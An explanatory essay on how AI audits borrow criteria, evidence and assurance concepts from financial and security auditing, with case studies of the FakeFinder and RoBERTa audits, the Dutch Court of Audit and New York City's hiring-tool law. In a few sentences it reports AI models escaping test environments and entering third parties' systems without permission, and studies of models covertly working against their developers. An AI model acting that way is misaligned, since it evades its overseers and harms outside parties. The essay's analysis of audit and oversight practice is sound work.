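# Auditing AI systems with frameworks borrowed from finance and security

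## What an audit needs, and what AI auditors lack

An AI audit is an examination of an AI system, or of the organisation that builds or uses it, by someone independent of that organisation. The auditor compares what the organisation (the auditee) does with stated criteria and reports a conclusion that others, such as customers, regulators and directors, can rely on. Accountants have examined company accounts this way for well over a century, and banks, security firms and certification bodies have their own versions. AI auditing is much younger, and AI auditors have few settled criteria, procedures or past cases to follow, whether they are examining a tool that ranks job applicants or a frontier developer (a company that builds the most capable general-purpose models). They therefore use methods from other fields. Accounting provides ideas about evidence and independence, banking provides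 the practice of having a second team test a model, and security provides certificates and authorised attacks on a system. How much of this still works for AI depends on what an audit needs.

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). The accord is a one-page voluntary commitment, most of which appears in Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary*. Under the accord, each company should have internal controls, meaning procedures and technical measures that prevent, detect or correct failures. It should use them to monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, both in training and after release. The controls should cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical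 threats, and should stop models from hacking into other people's systems. An internal team, similar to a large company's internal audit team, should check that the controls work, and so should an outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the board should receive all the reports and see that the company fixes any problems they identify.

Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* connects the words about hacking with recent disclosures by three of the signatories. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models reached the internet from a test environment and entered third parties' systems without permission. Meta and OpenAI had reported tests in which models got out of the test environment.

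Trump called the accord "morally binding", but it carries no penalties, and Eastland (2026) observed in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that its operative verb is "should". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters it was only "a start", according to Basu (2026) in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*. The signatories named no auditing standard. The National Law Review pointed out that they also did not settle who qualifies as an auditor, what independence requires, how the auditor should test, what a report must contain or whether anyone outside the company will read it. Desai (2026) concluded in *Schellman CEO* that two developers could keep the same promise with assessments of vastly different rigour. Avani Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would presumably gain from stricter rules, but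 the conclusion follows from the accord's wording.

Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reported in mid-October that the administration's AI task force had adopted its charter. On 3 December its members met the companies to set dates. According to the White House's account of that meeting, in a Reuters report that ran as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, the companies agreed that by 31 December 2026 they would "form an internal team and hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" and announce a process for putting internal controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have "minimum internal standards for internal controls", and they "will aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026) quotes the news site Semafor reporting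 the same commitment on auditors. Semafor's reporter thought the meeting "adds heft" to an agreement that remains nonbinding.

As the White House described them, the January standards cover the companies' own controls and don't explain how an auditor should test those controls. Oddly, each company also hires its auditor a month before it has to settle the minimum that the auditor might hold it to. And an auditor whose job is to "monitor model safety" would be operating one of the controls that an auditor should be checking. That wording may be loose drafting, but it would be hard to imagine in a field with long experience of such audits.

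### A financial audit, part by part

Suppose a maker of machine tools reports sales of $200 million for the year. The figure is the company's own claim, and its managers are responsible for it. Whether it is right depends on what counts as a sale. On 30 December the company loaded a $3 million order onto a lorry, which reached the customer on 4 January. Under accounting rules, the company records the revenue when control of the goods passes to the customer, which usually depends on the shipping terms in the contract. The sale belongs to the old year if control passes at the factory gate, and to the new year if it passes on delivery. These rules are the audit's criteria, and two competent accountants who apply them to the same contract should usually reach the same answer.

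The auditor still has to find out whether the company followed those rules. A separate set of rules, the auditing standards, covers how to plan this work, how to choose which transactions to examine, when to seek evidence from outside the company, and what to write down so that another auditor can retrace the steps. In this case the auditor would select sales from the days on either side of the year's end, read the contracts and shipping papers, and write directly to customers to ask what they owed on 31 December. A customer's reply is stronger evidence than the company's ledger because the company didn't produce it. If errors turn up, the auditor adds them together and judges whether the total is material, meaning big enough to change the decisions of someone who relies on the accounts. An error of $3 million is 1.5 per cent of this company's sales but could be most of its profit.

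An audit is worth little if the auditor has a stake in the result, so auditors may not own shares in the client or check books they kept themselves. At the end, the auditor gives an opinion, most often that the accounts are fairly stated in all material respects. The auditor can also conclude that the accounts are fair except for a named problem, or that they are wrong, and can decline to give an opinion if there isn't enough evidence.

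Discussions of AI tend to blur the difference between criteria and auditing standards, because people call both "standards". For example, a rule that the developer must review every alert about a model's use of the internet within a day would be a criterion, an observable condition that the auditee either meets or fails. A rule that the auditor must pick which alerts to examine, rather than accepting the developer's selection, would be an auditing standard. A field can have many rules of one kind and almost none of the other.

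Accountants also distinguish two standard levels of assurance, which is the justified confidence that an auditor's conclusion gives to the people who rely on it. For reasonable assurance, which is high but not absolute, the auditor gathers enough evidence to state a positive conclusion. For limited assurance the auditor does less, mostly asking managers questions and checking whether the figures are consistent. The conclusion is then worded negatively, as a statement that nothing came to the auditor's attention to suggest that the accounts are materially wrong. In a limited engagement the accountant might ask the finance director how the company treats late shipments and compare December's sales with last year's. The accountant would very likely miss the lorry without having done anything wrong, and a reader who took the report as confirmation that the accounts were sound would have misread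 it.

### The accord in an auditor's terms

The accord commits each company to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator" to carry out "independent assessments". This commitment combines three different activities. An audit, as above, has an independent examiner, stated criteria and a reported conclusion. An assessment is less formal and often cooperative, and it may end in advice rather than a conclusion about compliance. An evaluation tests what a model or system does, such as whether a model can break into a practice network. An audit may use the result as evidence, just as it may use the customer's letter. If nobody at the company reads the alerts, an auditor of its controls would have to report that even if the model passes every evaluation.

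OpenAI's first steps under the accord are mostly assessments and evaluations. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the company signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, and linked them to its commitments under the accord. Apollo will study whether models could covertly work against their developers' intentions and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Transluce will look for gaps in OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Depending on the task, the assessors get intermediate versions of models, source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with staff. An auditor would want all of that access, but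 the agreements, as ITPro reported them, list subjects to study and set no conditions that OpenAI could fail to meet.

The accord does contain something like a criterion, that controls should be "operating as intended", but the developer decides what is intended. If a company designs a filter to catch only the crudest requests for help with a chemical weapon, and the filter catches them, an auditor could truthfully report that the control operates as intended. The company in the machine-tool example cannot choose its own meaning of "sale" in this way. The minimum standards due in January might close some of this gap, depending on who writes them and whether the six companies end up with the same ones. The signatories chose neither reasonable nor limited assurance, so a reader of two favourable reports could not tell from the accord how much work lay behind each.

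### What precedent supplies

Auditors in an established field have criteria that people already accept, procedures that others have tried, a way to tell who is competent, and a record of disputes and failures. The record matters because auditors can learn from it. In 1938, McKesson & Robbins, an American drug company, was found to have reported goods in stock and debts from customers that did not exist. Its auditors had examined the paperwork but had not inspected the goods, which the profession's rules did not then require. Within a year, American accountants had made it normal procedure to watch the stock count and write to customers. The auditor in the machine-tool example who writes to customers is applying a lesson from that failure.

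Audit criteria are easier to set for an AI system that has one job. An auditor of a hiring tool can compare the rates at which it passes men and women, and can then argue about what difference is acceptable. General-purpose models are harder to audit because nobody can list their uses in advance. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link* (Davis, Martin and Moon, 2026) describes a market in which a few companies supply models that other firms build into millions of further systems. In one of its examples, a commercial language model summarizes patient records for a second system that predicts clinical risk. Whether the language model is accurate enough depends on what the risk model does with a missing allergy or a wrong date, and the language model's developer may never know that a hospital is using it this way.

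AI audit procedures rely on immature measurement methods. An accountant who writes to a customer to confirm a debt can draw on generations of experience of how such replies mislead, but nobody has comparable experience of how well a model's test score predicts its behaviour in use. AI systems are so new, and replaced so quickly, that a procedure may be out of date before anyone learns whether it caught what it should have. Some published audits also measure only part of the system they set out to assess. Davis and colleagues cite an audit of systems for classifying melanoma, a skin cancer, that reported only measures of the model, such as sensitivity (the share of real cancers that it flags). A clinic's system also includes the camera, the software around the model and a doctor who may not believe the result. A more basic problem is that models can get out of the tests, as they did in the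 incidents at Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI.

There is also no agreement on who is competent to audit AI systems, whereas accountants must pass examinations and can lose their licences. Desai argues that technical evaluators understand models and attacks while assurance professionals understand controls and evidence, and that neither background qualifies a person to assess every part of an AI system. That seems right, and it suggests mixed teams, though no one has yet settled what the mix should be. Politics makes agreement harder. Eastland reported that Trump administration officials had viewed the groups best suited to the work with suspicion because many safety reviewers have ties to effective altruism, a movement whose supporters generally favour slower AI development. Some states have audit laws and there are proposals for oversight bodies, but there is little else to show who would have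 the authority to decide who is competent.

AI systems have often failed in public, but auditors have no public record of failed audits, in which an examiner gave a favourable conclusion, something then went wrong, and outsiders could review the examiner's work to see what it missed. The main reason is confidentiality. The contract, the scope, the evidence and usually the report stay between the auditor and the client, so the auditor of one company cannot learn from a mistake made at another. The accord does not change this, because its signatories did not commit to publishing audit reports. OpenAI has said that reports from its four assessors will come, and it describes public reporting as one aim of the work. This is the only gap that companies could close simply by deciding to, because better measurement will take research and open-ended use is part of what makes the models worth selling.

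### Evidence from the published literature

Davis and colleagues' August 2026 review gives some idea of how unsettled the published methods are. It is a scoping review, which maps the existing research on a subject without grading each study. It covers only audits of system integration, which examine how a model works with other components, its surroundings or other AI systems.

The authors compare AI audits with those in aerospace, which go back to the 1960s. Aerospace auditors are independent and external, follow a traceable process under a standard or certification scheme, and test at the level of the fault, so a fault of the whole system requires a test of the whole system. The industry still has failures despite this long practice, and the authors begin with two of them, the Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes of 2018 and 2019. The crashes killed 346 people after the company deployed updated control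 software without adequate review and pilots had not been trained to counter its errors.

For AI, the researchers searched six databases in November 2024 for documents whose titles, abstracts or keywords had a word such as "audit" within three words of a term such as "algorithmic" or "machine learning". Adding 77 documents from their own collection brought the total to 4,259. Once duplicates and retracted papers were removed, three reviewers screened the rest. They kept the 58 documents that proposed, conducted, supported, improved or reviewed an audit, provided that the audit examined an AI system and reached beyond the model.

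Of these, 65.5 per cent (38 documents) conceptualise or propose an audit approach rather than apply an existing one. The proposals come in more than 28 forms, and the 58 documents list 33 different qualities for audits to assess, about seven per document and 18 in one case. The most common is technical performance, which appears in 69 per cent of the documents. Oversight, meaning whether it is clear who has the authority to decide, appears in 6.9 per cent. Only 44.8 per cent of the documents use the word "auditor", and most of those do not give the auditor's position or qualifications. In nearly 40 per cent, the system's end-users take a leading part in the audit. Only 19 per cent (11 documents) describe an audit that produces a summary or report, and an accountant would struggle to recognise many of the others as audits.

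The count of 28 includes mobile applications, scorecards and plug-ins as well as frameworks and protocols, so not all of them are rival standards. The reviewers also chose not to define an audit and included work that used the term, so some of the disorder they found is a result of how they selected documents. Only 29.3 per cent of the documents cover general-purpose, generative or multi-modal systems (those that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images), compared with 34.5 per cent for healthcare uses, so the review is only loosely relevant to frontier developers.

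The review is even weaker evidence of what audit firms do for paying clients. Academic journals and conferences reward a new method over the tenth use of an old one, which alone would push up the share of proposals. A firm that runs the same procedure for forty clients has no reason to publish it and may have signed a contract that forbids it. Three of the documents (5.2 per cent) are industry white papers. The reviewers left out the standards of the International Organization for Standardization and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, some of which they could not access, although a commercial certifier would probably work from standards like these. Commercial practice could therefore be much more uniform than the literature, or just as scattered and less careful, and we cannot tell which from a count of published papers. The search closed in November 2024, almost two years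 before the accord, so it also missed whatever firms have built since.

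## How the first AI auditors chose their standards

Some of the first people to write about AI auditing expected to borrow standards that other auditors already used. ISACA, the professional association for IT auditors, told its members in *Auditing Artificial Intelligence* (2018) that they could audit AI with COBIT 2019, its general framework for managing information technology. In *Towards a Framework for Ethical Audits of AI Algorithms*, LaBrie and Steinke (2019) called for an ethical version of the "algorithm audit" that data scientist Cathy O'Neil had proposed in 2016. An outsider would look for biases and flaws in an algorithm and validate that it was "doing no harm", using procedures that an industry, or auditors worldwide, already accepted as best practice.

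Accepted auditing standards existed, but an auditor who follows them perfectly still needs criteria that define harm. On the ethical side, Laine (2021), in *Ethics-based AI auditing core drivers and dimensions*, credits LaBrie and Steinke with a "PAPA framework". In information systems research, that name usually refers to privacy, accuracy, property and accessibility, four ethical issues that Richard Mason identified in 1986. If LaBrie and Steinke meant Mason's PAPA, it gives an auditor four issues to examine but no way to tell whether the findings are acceptable.

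*Can AI be Auditable?* (Verma, Padh and Thelisson, 2025) cites LaBrie and Steinke for the point that audits are widely thought to promote trust in financial accounting and security. That trust rests on tools and expertise that AI auditors still lack, so calling an AI assessment an "audit" doesn't automatically make it as trustworthy.

### The FakeFinder audit

In 2021 a two-person team at IQT Labs, part of a non-profit firm that invests in technology for US intelligence agencies, tried to turn a published ethics framework into a working audit. Brennen and Ashley describe in *AI Assurance* how they spent July to September examining FakeFinder, an open-source tool that predicts whether a video is a deepfake (a video altered with a deep learning model). Their colleagues had built the tool around six detection models from outside developers, five of which were the top performers in a public contest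 that Facebook launched in December 2019. The colleagues had added the surrounding software, including the screen that shows users the predictions.

Andrea Brennen's background was in design and Ryan Ashley's in software and security. They got legal advice from BNH.AI, a Washington law firm that specialises in AI liability. Like a bank's second team, Brennen and Ashley had not built what they tested. But they were colleagues of the developers and had set few pass-or-fail conditions for the tool, so their work was closer to an assessment than to an audit. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders tend to doubt internal audits, partly because organisations rarely release the results. IQT Labs did publish its results, though they were unflattering.

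Earlier that year IQT Labs and BNH.AI had collected 169 failures of AI tools that the news media reported between 1988 and 2021. They judged 95 per cent unintentional, which leaves eight or nine deliberate attacks. In the unintentional failures, developers had not validated a model properly or had not noticed a bias in its training data, or users had misunderstood what a result meant. The collection gives a poor estimate of how often attackers are to blame, because a journalist can find someone whom a biased system has wronged, but the victim of a successful attack on a fraud filter may never notice it. Brennen and Ashley acknowledge that the media cover only a fraction of failures. The collection was still a good reason not to spend the whole audit on attacks, which were then a popular research subject.

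Brennen and Ashley chose the *AI Ethics Framework for the Intelligence Community*, which the Office of the Director of National Intelligence had issued in June 2020. It is a long series of questions for the people who build and manage AI tools, and they decided that three months was too short to answer all of them rigorously. They kept four sections, which covered the tool's purpose and risks, human judgment and accountability, bias, and testing. They then examined FakeFinder from the perspectives of ethics, user experience, bias and cybersecurity, asking in each case whether the tool was giving them what they thought it was. This was a sensible way to reduce the work, but another team using the same framework could have kept other sections and reported on quite different risks.

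Brennen and Ashley could not answer the ethics questions without knowing who would use FakeFinder and for what, so they imagined an intelligence analyst sifting through videos of uncertain origin. They then filled in an "ethical matrix", a grid with columns for autonomy, well-being and justice and a row for each group the tool might affect. O'Neil and Hanna Gunn had described the exercise for people without training in ethics. Brennen and Ashley began with six groups, including the analysts, the people in the training videos and the people in any video an analyst might upload. After interviewing FakeFinder's developers and completing the grid, they showed it to a lawyer, a disinformation expert, an AI policy specialist and a media ethicist, none of whom had any connection to the tool. These conversations led them to make a second grid, which focused on wrong predictions and added two groups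 they had missed, media consumers and video producers.

The grid is good for finding people an auditor has forgotten. But it has no scale for rating harm, so two careful teams could fill in the same box and disagree about whether the harm in it should stop the tool's release. Brennen and Ashley left part of that decision to future users, recommending that any organisation adopting FakeFinder decide in advance how confident a prediction must be before someone may act on it.

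### A face-swap detector

The audit's most useful finding came from comparing what users would believe about FakeFinder with what its models had learned. Brennen and Ashley concluded that every "fake" in the contest's training data was probably a face swap, in which software puts one person's face onto another person's movements. The organisers had not told the contestants this, and then scored the models on a test set with other kinds of fake, including videos altered simply, such as by changing the frame rate. Because the auditors did not know exactly how Facebook had defined "fake" in that test set, they could not tell which other manipulations the models would catch.

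The limitation mattered more because neither FakeFinder's documentation nor its interface mentioned it. An analyst could upload a clip of a politician, slowed down to make him seem drunk, get a low score and conclude that the clip was genuine. Fischer later wrote in *Interrogating RoBERTa* that FakeFinder could only reliably identify face swaps. This is a slightly stronger claim than the auditors' own, since they had shown only that nobody knew how well it did on anything else.

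The auditors used the claims in the tool's own name and documentation as their criterion, much as a financial auditor tests a company's reported sales. They therefore needed no ethics framework to judge this finding.

Brennen and Ashley also had clear standards for the cybersecurity part, because programmers already agree on many basic precautions. They attacked the tool as an intruder might and found ordinary software vulnerabilities, some serious enough to let an outsider take control of the system. Established development practices would have prevented these, but data scientists don't always follow them when building prototypes. FakeFinder was a prototype, and the auditors thought the danger was that someone would mistake it for a finished product.

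### A threshold from discrimination law

The auditors had much less guidance when they tested for bias. Brennen and Ashley found no precedent for such tests on a model that detects face swaps. The first difficulty was deciding whose race and gender to count, because a face-swapped video shows one person's face on another person's body. On the first model they tested, Selimsef, they ran the analysis separately for faces and for bodies. The results were similar, so they used only faces for the second model, NTech. They did not test the other four models for bias.

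BNH.AI advised on the method and ran the tests. It used a small sample of the contest's videos, in which the team had labelled people by hand as looking East Asian, South Asian, Black, White, female or male. The auditors acknowledged that the people in the videos might describe themselves differently, and that the labelling could have introduced further bias.

The firm proposed a threshold based on the four-fifths rule, which US regulators devised for hiring. If an employer's tests pass 50 per cent of White applicants, they should pass at least 40 per cent of applicants from any other group, or the employer may have to justify the tests. In BNH.AI's version, a model had to detect at least four fakes in each protected group for every five in the comparison group. Both models fell short for South Asian faces, though Brennen and Ashley suspected this was because the sample had too few of them.

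The rule has a different meaning when applied to videos instead of jobs. A job applicant wants to be selected, but a person in a genuine video does not want a detector to flag it. A minimum flagging rate protects people whom fakes impersonate, because it limits how many fakes the model may miss. It does not protect people whose real videos the model wrongly flags, so a model that flagged East Asian faces far too often would easily pass.

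BNH.AI caught that problem with a separate comparison of error rates. NTech's false positive rate, the share of genuine videos that it wrongly flagged, was 6.44 times as high for East Asian faces as for White faces. The ratio is disturbing, but an analyst cannot tell from it alone how often the tool is wrong. If NTech wrongly flagged 1 per cent of genuine videos of White people, it would flag about 6 per cent of those of East Asian people. If the first figure were 10 per cent, the second would be about 64 per cent, and nobody should use the model.

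The choice of data also affected the verdict. The firm ran tests of statistical significance on the scores that the models gave to actual fakes. NTech's results were acceptable on the training data but not on separate test data, where scores differed by 10.67 per cent between White and Black faces and by 11.08 per cent between men and women. Test data are the better guide to how a model will behave in use, but an auditor free to choose the data could have reported the training result instead.

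Brennen and Ashley wrote that they had borrowed acceptable thresholds from areas such as housing and fair lending, where standards existed. But the one threshold with a legal history produced the result they trusted least, and they described their most worrying figures, Selimsef's uneven error rates, as "largely untested in regulatory or litigation settings". Asking what a client could defend in court, as a lawyer with duties to that client would, is also different from asking what is fair to the people in the videos. The auditors gave FakeFinder no pass or fail verdict, but recommended that its developers fix the biases before anyone used it for real decisions, and that someone test the remaining four models.

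### RoBERTa and 7,000 languages

In 2022 IQT Labs audited RoBERTa, a language model that Facebook had released in 2019. The team had gained two data scientists, an engineer experienced in quality assurance and a data visualisation specialist, but Brennen told Fischer that the work was "much harder". FakeFinder had a screen, a purpose and a plausible user, whereas RoBERTa is a component that programmers build into other software. The auditors therefore had to invent a use for the model before they could assess whether it was suited to that use.

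The data scientists imagined someone with a pile of documents who wanted a list of everyone named in them. For this user, a model that found English names but missed Russian or Arabic ones would be seriously biased. They took 13 English-language novels, including *The Great Gatsby* and *Anne of Green Gables*, and randomly replaced the characters' names with names common in other languages. In the Russian version, Anne might become Ольга or even Сергей. Because the rest of the text stayed the same, any drop in recognition had to come from the names.

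RoBERTa showed no significant bias in most of the languages. Ricardo Calix, one of the data scientists, admitted that this frustrated the team at first, because they had expected to find some. Performance fell only when they tried names in Saisiyat, a language of northern Taiwan. This led them to think that the model relied less on grammar and context than on groups of letters that are typical of names. Adding "son" to "Sofía" made the model recognise it more reliably, while adding three Saisiyat characters to a name had the opposite effect. In testing for bias, the team had also found a security weakness, because someone could use this to keep a name off the list.

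The auditors had tried more than a dozen languages by then. The world has over 7,000, and Fischer asks whether auditors should test them all. Someone would have to compile a reliable list of names in every language and decide how large a drop counts as a failure, and in which languages. Computing time would be a smaller obstacle, since 13 novels in 7,000 versions make 91,000 texts. The standard for failure could also depend on who uses the system. An agency that searches Taiwanese records should care a good deal about Saisiyat names, while a British insurer might reasonably accept a weakness there.

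Questions like those in the intelligence community's framework can prompt an auditor to test for bias, but without a threshold the auditor doesn't know when to stop. If the RoBERTa team had stopped testing one language earlier, they would have reported no significant bias and could have claimed just as fairly to have answered the question. Statistical methods can help an auditor decide how many cases to test, but not which failures a user should accept. When a model has no particular user, nobody is in a position to decide that.

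The lack of a specific use for RoBERTa also made the rest of the audit harder. Ashley had to choose the software through which data scientists might run the model. He found a significant vulnerability in that software, but without a complete product he could not analyse its security as a whole. The ethics assessment was harder still, and Brennen compared it to evaluating "the ethical implications of a hammer". She expected the team to audit only tools and systems in future.

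An auditor of a frontier developer can't easily make the same choice, because the developer's main product is a general-purpose model. But the auditor has an advantage over the RoBERTa team, because developers now publish rules for how customers may use their models, and these exclude at least some uses. The analyst in the FakeFinder audit was imaginary, so the auditors had assumed a use in both cases, though the assumption was easier to make for FakeFinder.

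### Government and commercial auditors

A national audit office is better placed than a small laboratory to decide what counts as a pass, and the Netherlands Court of Audit had a pressing reason to try. Verma and colleagues recount that the Dutch government resigned in 2021 after an algorithm used to detect childcare benefit fraud led to false accusations against more than 20,000 families. In *An Audit of 9 Algorithms used by the Dutch Government* (2022), the Court examined nine algorithms against a framework it had published the year before. The Court built the framework from data protection law, existing rules on IT controls and information security, and ethics guidelines from an expert group appointed by the European Commission.

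*Ethics-based AI auditing* (Laine, Minkkinen and Mäntymäki, 2024) lists the four principles behind those guidelines: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness and explicability. Laine and colleagues warn that such abstract principles take significant work to put into practice, and that companies may publish them mainly to improve their reputations. The Dutch auditors did much of that work by writing basic requirements, so they could report plainly that three of the nine algorithms met them all. The Court picked the nine instead of drawing them at random, so this result isn't an estimate for the whole Dutch government. The Court had an easier task than Brennen and Ashley in one respect, because data protection law and government security rules already bound the agencies it audited.

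Commercial auditors seem to have borrowed the stages of a financial audit more successfully than its criteria. Schiff, Kelley and Camacho Ibáñez (2024), in *The Emergence of Artificial Intelligence Ethics Auditing*, interviewed 34 people who worked in or around AI ethics auditing in seven countries. They found that the audits followed the stages of financial auditing but tended to involve few of the people a system affects, lack measures of success, and produce no report for outsiders. The auditors concentrated on bias, privacy and explainability, and many struggled to work out what regulations and standards required of them. Because interviewees had some reason to make their own trade sound orderly, the resemblance to financial auditing may be weaker than they suggested, and their reports of gaps are probably more reliable.

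## Turning laws and principles into audit criteria

Many commercial AI auditors have found requirements unclear. When accountants face this problem, *ISAE 3000 (Revised)* (2013), an international standard for examining subjects other than past financial results, gives them a rule. Before accepting an engagement, they must decide whether its criteria are suitable, and if they are not, they must normally refuse the work. The standard was issued by the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB), which writes rules about how auditors work.

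### Five tests for suitable criteria

Criteria under ISAE 3000 must be relevant, complete, reliable, neutral and understandable. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, explains each term. Relevant criteria lead to conclusions that help the report's readers make decisions, and complete criteria leave out nothing that could affect the conclusion. Criteria are reliable if similarly qualified auditors would get reasonably consistent results from them in similar circumstances. Neutral criteria lead to unbiased conclusions, and understandable criteria lead to clear ones.

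An auditor who finds the criteria unsuitable must raise this with the client. If the client can't change them, the auditor must decline the engagement unless a law requires it. An auditor who is legally required to proceed may not claim in the report to have followed ISAE 3000. An auditor who discovers the problem after starting work must consider withdrawing, and may not give a clean conclusion if they continue. The report's intended readers must also be able to see the criteria. For example, a developer could not commission a public report on its compliance with a policy that it keeps secret.

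Suppose the vendor of a hiring tool asks an accountant to confirm that "the system is fair". This principle passes the relevance test, because applicants, employers and regulators want to know whether it is true. It fails the completeness test, because it doesn't specify which groups to compare, at which hiring stage, or whether to include age and disability as well as sex and race.

It fails the reliability test most clearly. If 100 men and 100 women apply, and the tool selects 40 of the men and 28 of the women, an auditor who thinks a fair tool selects both sexes at similar rates would report that this one is unfair. But if 50 of the men and 35 of the women could do the job, and the tool selected only from them, it selected 80 per cent of the qualified applicants of each sex (40 of 50 men and 28 of 35 women). An auditor who cares about how the tool treats qualified people would report that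 it is fair. Two competent auditors can therefore reach opposite conclusions without either making a mistake.

The vendor can calculate the result under each definition of fairness and then adopt the one that suits it, so the principle isn't neutral. A rejected applicant who reads the report will probably take the familiar word "fair" to mean something other than what the vendor tested.

*Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance* (Ema, Sato and colleagues, 2023) lists propositions that an AI audit might try to prove. It came from a University of Tokyo study group that included staff from Deloitte's Japanese audit firm. The group added that the parties must agree on a definition of fairness beforehand. Its version of transparency is easier to audit because it includes whether someone can reproduce the system's outputs.

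The vendor could replace its principle with a narrower claim: "In the year to 30 June, the tool selected women at no less than 80 per cent of the rate at which it selected men." Two auditors with the same data should now agree on whether the tool met this criterion, and most readers can understand the result. Whether the criterion is neutral depends on who chose 80 per cent and why. It may also be less complete than readers want, because a tool could meet it while rejecting nearly every disabled applicant or picking people at random. The vendor can add criteria for these cases, but each requires another decision about what to measure and how much is acceptable.

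### The criterion audit

*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (Lam, Davidovic and colleagues, 2024) sets out a full procedure for this kind of work. In a "criterion audit", an independent outsider determines whether an algorithmic system meets the requirements of a law or another framework. The criteria are public, and precise enough for the auditor to form an unambiguous opinion on each. Lam and colleagues all work for BABL AI, which has sold such audits since 2022, so they know the practical difficulties. They acknowledge that they have a business interest in the wider use of audits.

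The auditor first uses a questionnaire or staff interviews to learn how the system works and which of the company's processes are relevant to the law. For a hiring tool, the auditor asks whether anyone has tested it for bias. The company then submits documents to show that it meets each criterion. The auditor reviews them, asks for more if necessary, and forms a first opinion.

Next, the auditor checks whether the evidence is true, for example by reading official communication logs or watching staff repeat a calculation, and only then settles on a final opinion. The company may check a draft of the report for factual errors. In the published version, the auditor states whether the company met each criterion, the overall outcome and a formal opinion, along with details such as the scope of the work and the level of assurance. Finally, the system receives a certificate that shows whether it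 passed or failed.

Lam and colleagues applied this procedure to New York City's law on hiring tools and wrote 14 criteria. Eight concern the statistical analysis, and most of those require the company to define something, such as the tool, the data, or what counts as a positive outcome for a candidate. The auditor then judges whether the definition is reasonable. In one of their examples, the company's risk assessment shows that candidates on the first page of search results are much more likely to hear from a recruiter. The auditor would then have to check whether the company's measure of selection accounts for this, since a tool could give men and women similar scores and still put mostly men on the first page.

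The other six criteria cover governance and risk assessment. Somebody at the company must be accountable for the risk of bias and have clear duties that they have carried out. The company must also have identified and evaluated the risks. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that the law doesn't mention governance, but they think nobody can trust the statistics without it. That is a reasonable view of good practice, but an employer could then comply with the law and fail an audit meant to measure compliance with it. Yet none of the 14 criteria limits how far the selection rates for men and women may differ.

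Lam and colleagues also wrongly credit the IAASB with developing the International Financial Reporting Standards, the rules by which companies in many countries prepare their accounts. The International Accounting Standards Board (IASB) develops those rules, and the IAASB writes the standards for auditors. They also expand GAAS, an American abbreviation for generally accepted auditing standards, as "generally accepted accounting standards". Neither error changes their procedure, but the distinction between accounting and auditing standards bears on their proposal. In accounting, one body writes the criteria and another writes the auditing standards, and auditors have to apply both. For the New York audits, BABL AI's staff wrote the criteria and the procedure themselves and then used both on paying clients.

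### Who runs the tests

An auditor can test an AI system directly or check tests that the company has run. Accountants make a similar distinction under ISAE 3000. In a direct engagement, the auditor measures the subject against the criteria. In an attestation engagement, someone else, usually the company, does the measuring, and the auditor gives a conclusion on the result.

Lam and colleagues prefer that auditors verify a company's own tests rather than run new ones. They think direct testing may protect better against rubber-stamping, but that verification is more efficient when a company has many systems and an internal audit team. They also argue that auditors who run their own tests may not be independent enough to judge how rigorous those tests were.

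The argument from efficiency is convincing, but the argument about distance is less so. An accountant who writes to a client's customers gathers evidence directly and is no less independent. The greater danger is that the company controls what the auditor sees. Suppose the company's data in the example above leave out 20 of the women the tool rejected, perhaps because an early filter removed them before anyone recorded a score. The tool now appears to have selected 28 of 80 women, or 35 per cent, which is 87.5 per cent of the men's rate instead of 70 per cent. The auditor could watch staff repeat the calculation and find no error.

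An auditor who compared the data with the employer's count of applications would notice that 20 women were missing. Whether the auditor has to make that comparison depends largely on the level of assurance. For reasonable assurance under ISAE 3000, the auditor must evaluate the controls over how the company prepared its figures, and must do more than ask staff whether those controls exist. For limited assurance, the auditor need only consider the process the company used to prepare them. Verification can be rigorous if the auditor checks the data as well as the arithmetic.

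### New York City's hiring-tool law

Since July 2023, New York City's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced Local Law 144, which applies to automated tools that screen candidates for jobs or promotion. An employer may use such a tool only if an independent auditor has done a "bias audit" of it within the past year. The employer must also publish a summary of the results and tell candidates that it uses the tool.

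The city defines the calculation in *§ 5-300 Definitions*, in the Rules of the City of New York. A group's selection rate is the number of its members who move forward divided by the number who applied. Its impact ratio is that rate divided by the rate for the most selected group. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 28 of 100 women, the rates are 0.40 and 0.28, and the women's impact ratio is 0.28 ÷ 0.40 = 0.70. For a tool that gives scores, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample.

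*§ 5-301 Bias Audit*, from the same rules, requires ratios for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for combined categories such as Black women. The auditor must also report how many people the calculations omit because their sex or race is unknown. The auditor may leave out the ratio for any category that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data.

The rules set no pass mark. According to DCWP's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule for Local Law 144* (2023), the calculations are consistent with federal guidelines on employee selection. Those guidelines are also the source of the four-fifths rule that BNH.AI adapted for FakeFinder, but the city adopted the calculation without the threshold. DCWP confirms in its questions and answers for employers, *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results". The employer in the example can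 publish its 0.70 and keep using the tool, as long as it obeys the separate laws against discrimination.

One of the city's sample tables shows an impact ratio of 0.33 for Asian women. That group has only 12 people, three of whom scored above the median. One more such score would have raised the ratio to 0.44, which is a good reason not to treat figures for small groups as conclusive.

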